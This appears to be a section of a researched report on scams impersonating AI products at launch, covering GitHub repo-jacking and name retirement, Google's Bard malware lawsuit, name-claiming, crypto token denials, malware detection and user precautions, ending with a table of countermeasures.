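GitHub has a rule against one way of exploiting a name change, but the rule did not protect the name that Peter Steinberger lost while renaming Clawdbot. GitHub's *Username changes* states that anyone can claim an account's old name after a rename. A repository's address consists of the account name and the repository name. Suppose the makers of Talvero keep their code at talvero/agent and rename the account to talvero-ai. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address to the new one. If a stranger then claims "talvero" and creates a repository named "agent", the forwarding stops and visitors to the old address reach the stranger's repository.

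Repo-jacking means taking over the old address of a code repository. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) describes a case from May 2022, in which a security researcher took over the old address of a PHP package. Packagist, a registry that automatically collected new versions from GitHub, then distributed whatever the researcher published there. Registries such as npm are safer in this respect because publishing a new version of an existing package requires the maintainer's login.

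To prevent repo-jacking, when an account is renamed, GitHub permanently retires the combination of its old name and the name of any popular repository. GitHub's *Username reference* defines the threshold as more than 100 clones (copies made with a programmer's tool) or more than 100 uses in GitHub's automation system during the week before the name change. GitHub leaves other old addresses available because retiring them all would inconvenience users with a legitimate reason to reuse one. SecurityWeek reports that researchers kept finding ways around the rule, including one that the security firm Checkmarx discovered and GitHub then fixed.

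Clawdbot's repository had about 60,000 stars, almost certainly enough for GitHub to retire its combination of account and repository name. A stranger who claimed the project's old organisation name therefore could not have put a fake at the repository's old address. But Steinberger lost his personal account name, and GitHub does not retire account names on their own. The new holder could use the profile page and create repositories under any name that GitHub had not retired. Mentions of the old account name do not forward to the new one, so people who followed them would have reached the new holder's profile.

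Steinberger complained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that none of the services he used protected a name while its owner was changing it. Platforms could do so by holding every released name for a few weeks, or by letting the owner keep it as a second name for the same account. Either measure would have stopped whoever claimed @clawdbot in five seconds. GitHub wants to avoid the inconvenience that permanently retiring names would cause other users, and a temporary hold would inconvenience them far less.

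A developer without Steinberger's contacts may struggle to get a lost name back. GitHub states that it reviews requests to release a claimed name only if they are valid trademark complaints, and a new project may have no trademark.

### Google's case over fake Bard software

In November 2023, Google sued three unidentified people over password-stealing malware disguised as Bard, its chatbot at the time. SecurityWeek's *Google Suing Cybercriminals Who Delivered Malware via Fake Bard Downloads* explains that they had set up social media pages and run advertisements for sites where Bard could supposedly be downloaded. Bard ran in a browser, so there was nothing to download. According to ETCentric's *Google Seeks Out Scammers Using Bard to Spread Malware* (2023), the defendants were believed to be in Vietnam and advertised an "unpublished" version of Bard on Facebook, using Google's branding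 and photographs of its chief executive.

Google based its complaint on trademark infringement. PhoneArena's *Scammers use fake links to Google's chatbot Bard to steal login data* adds that Google asked a federal court in California for a permanent injunction and for damages, including the money the scammers had made. Damages are worth little if nobody can identify the defendants or collect from them abroad. An injunction is more useful if it leads hosting companies and social networks to act quickly, but it does not bind a different group that copies the scam. The scammers had tried to steal financial information from small businesses and advertisers. Advertisers were targeted again in October 2026.

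Microsoft's case against Fox Tempest had a more practical target, a service that many criminals relied on and whose website and servers Microsoft could seize. The scammers in the Bard case relied on social media pages and advertisements, which are easy to replace. A suit against a shared supplier can therefore disrupt many scams at once, including some unrelated to AI, such as those in which Fox Tempest's customers imitated Microsoft Teams and other office software.

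### Names, downloads and signatures at launch

The clearest evidence for claiming names early comes from Clawdbot's two name changes. Steinberger rushed the first, and strangers took three names. He planned the second in secret, and strangers took none of the names he had prepared. He said the planning took about ten hours, not counting the work of renaming the program itself. That is little time for a company with a launch team, but for one unpaid developer it can mean more than a working day away from the product.

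Developers have more than domains to secure. Steinberger listed accounts on X and GitHub, packages on npm and an entry on Docker's registry, from which people download ready-to-run software. Malwarebytes also advises developers to register likely misspellings before a public name change and to watch for copied repositories. No one has measured whether that advice helped in the OpenClaw case, where someone copied the website anyway.

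Some of this preparation conflicts with platform rules. GitHub prohibits reserving account names or holding them inactive for future use, and it may remove such accounts without notice. Steinberger described his plan as a list of names "we have to squat". GitHub is unlikely to object to an account left empty for two days before a launch, but a developer who holds a dozen spare names for a year is breaking the same rule as a speculator.

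Keeping the old names after a rename is sensible but sometimes impossible. Steinberger, for example, had to give up the old domains to Anthropic. On social media, a developer can open a new account and leave the old one in place with a notice. This avoids a race to reclaim the old name, but the followers don't carry over to the new account.

Every launch also needs one official download page, even if there is nothing to download. DeepSeek had none on GitHub for V4, so searches there turned up the fake with no official page alongside it. On 24 April 2026, the day of the preview, DeepSeek reminded people on X to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company. The reminder didn't cover downloads, and someone searching GitHub for an installer would not have seen it. A GitHub page saying "there is no installer, and the model is on Hugging Face" would have appeared in the same search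 as the fake. Whether people would have clicked on it is untested, and a copy can still rank higher than the official page, as one did for OpenClaw.

Developers can also sign their releases so that users can check who published a file. But a signature helps only people who know which name to expect. Fox Tempest's customers had valid signatures, and the fake photo in November carried the name of a real company unrelated to photography. Someone installing an unfamiliar agent may not know its developer's name.

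Build provenance, a newer method, records which repository and automated process produced a package. GitHub reports that npm, PyPI and two other package sources support it. It could expose a package that was not built from its stated source code, a mismatch that the fake OpenClaw installer exploited on GitHub. An impostor could still publish an accurate record that points to their own repository, so users would also need to know which repository is the real one.

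### Denying a token

A developer cannot reserve the name of a crypto token, which leaves only a public denial. Four denials by people or companies whose products had inspired tokens give some idea of what to expect:

| Denial | Timing | What happened to the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, for his companies, November 2023 | At the start of the weekend when traders created over 400 Grok tokens | Their market capitalisation passed $10 million |
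| DeepSeek, 10 January 2025 | Six days after the creation of the largest token | It peaked at about $48 million more than two weeks later |
| DeepSeek, 6 February 2025 | Over a week after that peak | Prices fell to nearly zero |
| Steinberger, 27 January 2026 | After CLAWD had lost about half its peak value | It fell from about $8 million to under $800,000 |

Token prices rose despite the two early denials and collapsed just after the two later ones. Most tokens of this kind collapse soon after their peak whether or not anyone denies them, so these cases don't show that late denials work better. Publicity also matters. In early January 2025 few traders had heard of DeepSeek, so few had reason to read its post, although the wording was clear: "DeepSeek has not issued any cryptocurrency."

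Steinberger's case is the best evidence that a denial can move a price, because FastBull, a trading news site, reports that the price fell by over 90% immediately after his post. The DeepSeek figures are less precise. Bloomingbit relays a Sina Finance report, published three days after the February notice, that covers 75 tokens together and does not give their prices before and after.

An effective denial protects people who would otherwise have bought the token, but it leaves existing holders with losses because they can no longer find buyers. Someone who had bought $1,000 of CLAWD when its market capitalisation was $8 million would have held coins worth less than $100 after the denial. People who had sold earlier, possibly including the token's creator, kept their money. An earlier denial would leave fewer people with losses, but there is little time to issue one. In the study by Chen and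 colleagues, the first profit-taking in the median suspected rug pull came 35 minutes after the token was created.

A developer has to announce before the launch that there will be no token, and put the statement where people download the product. DeepSeek's February 2025 notice, which left the token denial to a comment underneath, was more useful against other scams. The Standard reports that the notice called all accounts in the founder's name fake and warned that any charge connected with the company's WeChat group was fraudulent. A reader about to pay for an "official DeepSeek group" could apply that warning without investigating the seller.

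OpenClaw went further and banned discussion of finance and crypto on its chat server. Steinberger told Okoth that promoters ignored the server's rules and contacted him on Telegram instead. Still, a complete ban is easy to enforce because moderators do not have to decide which coin is a scam, and a newcomer who sees a token advertised there can tell that the project has not approved it. The ban has no effect on X, where most of the promotion took place. Steinberger also refused the trading fees that promoters offered him. Accepting them would have made any later denial hard to believe.

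### Detection on the victim's computer

Security software can still stop a fake installer that has got past the platform, the search engine and the user. Sophos concluded from its year of cases that ordinary methods of detecting how malware arrives and behaves had been decisive against fake AI software. One fake Claude page instructed visitors to paste in a command that used a standard Windows tool to fetch a package named after Claude. A second command ran code in memory and tried to hide it inside the browser. Security software can recognise this behaviour without any information about Claude, so it also works against fake versions of a product released the same day.

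The finding comes only from cases that Sophos noticed. It excludes any infection that its software missed completely, so it does not show what share of fake installers such software stops. Most of the cases also came from organisations that pay analysts to monitor their computers. Microsoft believes most of the devices affected by the March campaign belonged to consumers, who rarely have such monitoring.

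Attackers also try to delay detection. Microsoft notes that security products tend to detect signed malware less often in the first hours or days, which is when most victims fall for a launch scam. The "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" did nothing suspicious until the user clicked "Continue", which an automated test system might never do. The fake photo shut itself down if nobody had touched the mouse or keyboard for a minute. The fake DeepSeek installer went through at least three versions in three days.

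Employers can reduce the number of fakes that staff install by allowing only approved software. Sophos recommends limiting AI tools to their makers' verified sites and blocking known misspelled addresses, but it does not compare companies that follow this advice with companies that do not. An approved list would probably work well against an unfamiliar installer, but a list that accepts any program signed by a known company would also admit the genuine Microsoft and Canon programs that attackers used to load malware. Pasted commands pose a similar problem because they run in tools built into the operating system.

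An employee who wants a new agent that is not on the company's approved list may install it on a personal computer, so the list has to keep up with demand. If the company offered a checked copy on its own network, employees would not need to search for one. Legitimate AI tools also set off security alarms, as Sophos found, and this creates extra work for security teams. A team that grows tired of these alarms may switch them off for AI tools, which would make fake agents harder to detect.

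### What users can check

Sophos calls installing AI software only from the maker's confirmed site the "earliest and best defense". This would have protected people from most of the fake installers of 2026, including those on GitHub. However, it only works if users can confirm which site is the maker's, and people looking for a week-old agent are often still trying to find that out. It also fails if the maker's own site hosts the lure, as in a case Sophos investigated that involved a shared ChatGPT conversation.

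A warning on the page does not stop every visitor. The fake Claude download page of July 2026 carried Anthropic's notice about user-generated content, and Huntress still found infections at 29 or more organisations. It is unknown how many other visitors the notice deterred. Anthropic could find out by showing different notices to randomly chosen visitors on harmless test pages and counting how many click "Download". "Anthropic did not make this page" would be a good notice to test, since visitors would not need to know what "user-generated" means.

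Users can also follow some rules that do not depend on recognising an address:

- Start from a source that existed before the launch, such as the company's main site or an account already known to be genuine, and follow its link to the product.
- Ignore advertisements when looking for a download.
- Never paste in a command to pass a "human" check or fix an error on a web page.
- Treat a recently renamed product as a higher risk, as Malwarebytes advises, and save the official address once it is confirmed.

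These rules follow from how the documented scams worked. The first rule helps little with a project like Clawdbot, because most users had never heard of its developer and its old links led to pages controlled by strangers for several hours.

The table below also includes the main measures at the level of domain names.

| Measure | Stage of the scam affected | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
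| Claiming names before a launch | Obtaining a convincing name | OpenClaw kept every name it had prepared | Impostors can add a word or use another platform |
| Suspending domains | Hosting the fake | Registrars and registries disabled 20% of reported domains within 24 hours | Most attacks last no longer than that |
| Removing pages, apps and accounts | Hosting the fake | Several removals within about a day; Microsoft estimates tens of thousands of infections prevented in one case | Operators return under another name |
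| Revoking certificates and seizing the signing service | Making malware look trustworthy | Over 1,000 revocations; complaints from criminals | Attackers can misuse genuine signed programs |
| Retiring old repository addresses | Taking over a released name | GitHub blocks reuse of popular addresses | The account name itself becomes free |
| Lawsuits | Running the operation | Microsoft seized a shared service | Defendants are often unknown or abroad |
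| One official download page | Searching for the product | Inferred from the search results for DeepSeek V4 | A copy can still rank higher |
| Denying any token | Selling to new buyers | CLAWD fell by over 90% after the denial | Existing holders bear the loss |
| Detecting malware on the computer | Running the fake installer | Decisive in the cases Sophos reviewed | Missed infections are not counted, and few consumers have monitoring |
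| Approved software lists | Installing the fake | Expert advice | Trusted programs and pasted commands can get around them |
| Notices on pages made by users | Trusting the page | Infections at 29 or more organisations despite a notice | The number of people it deterred is unknown |
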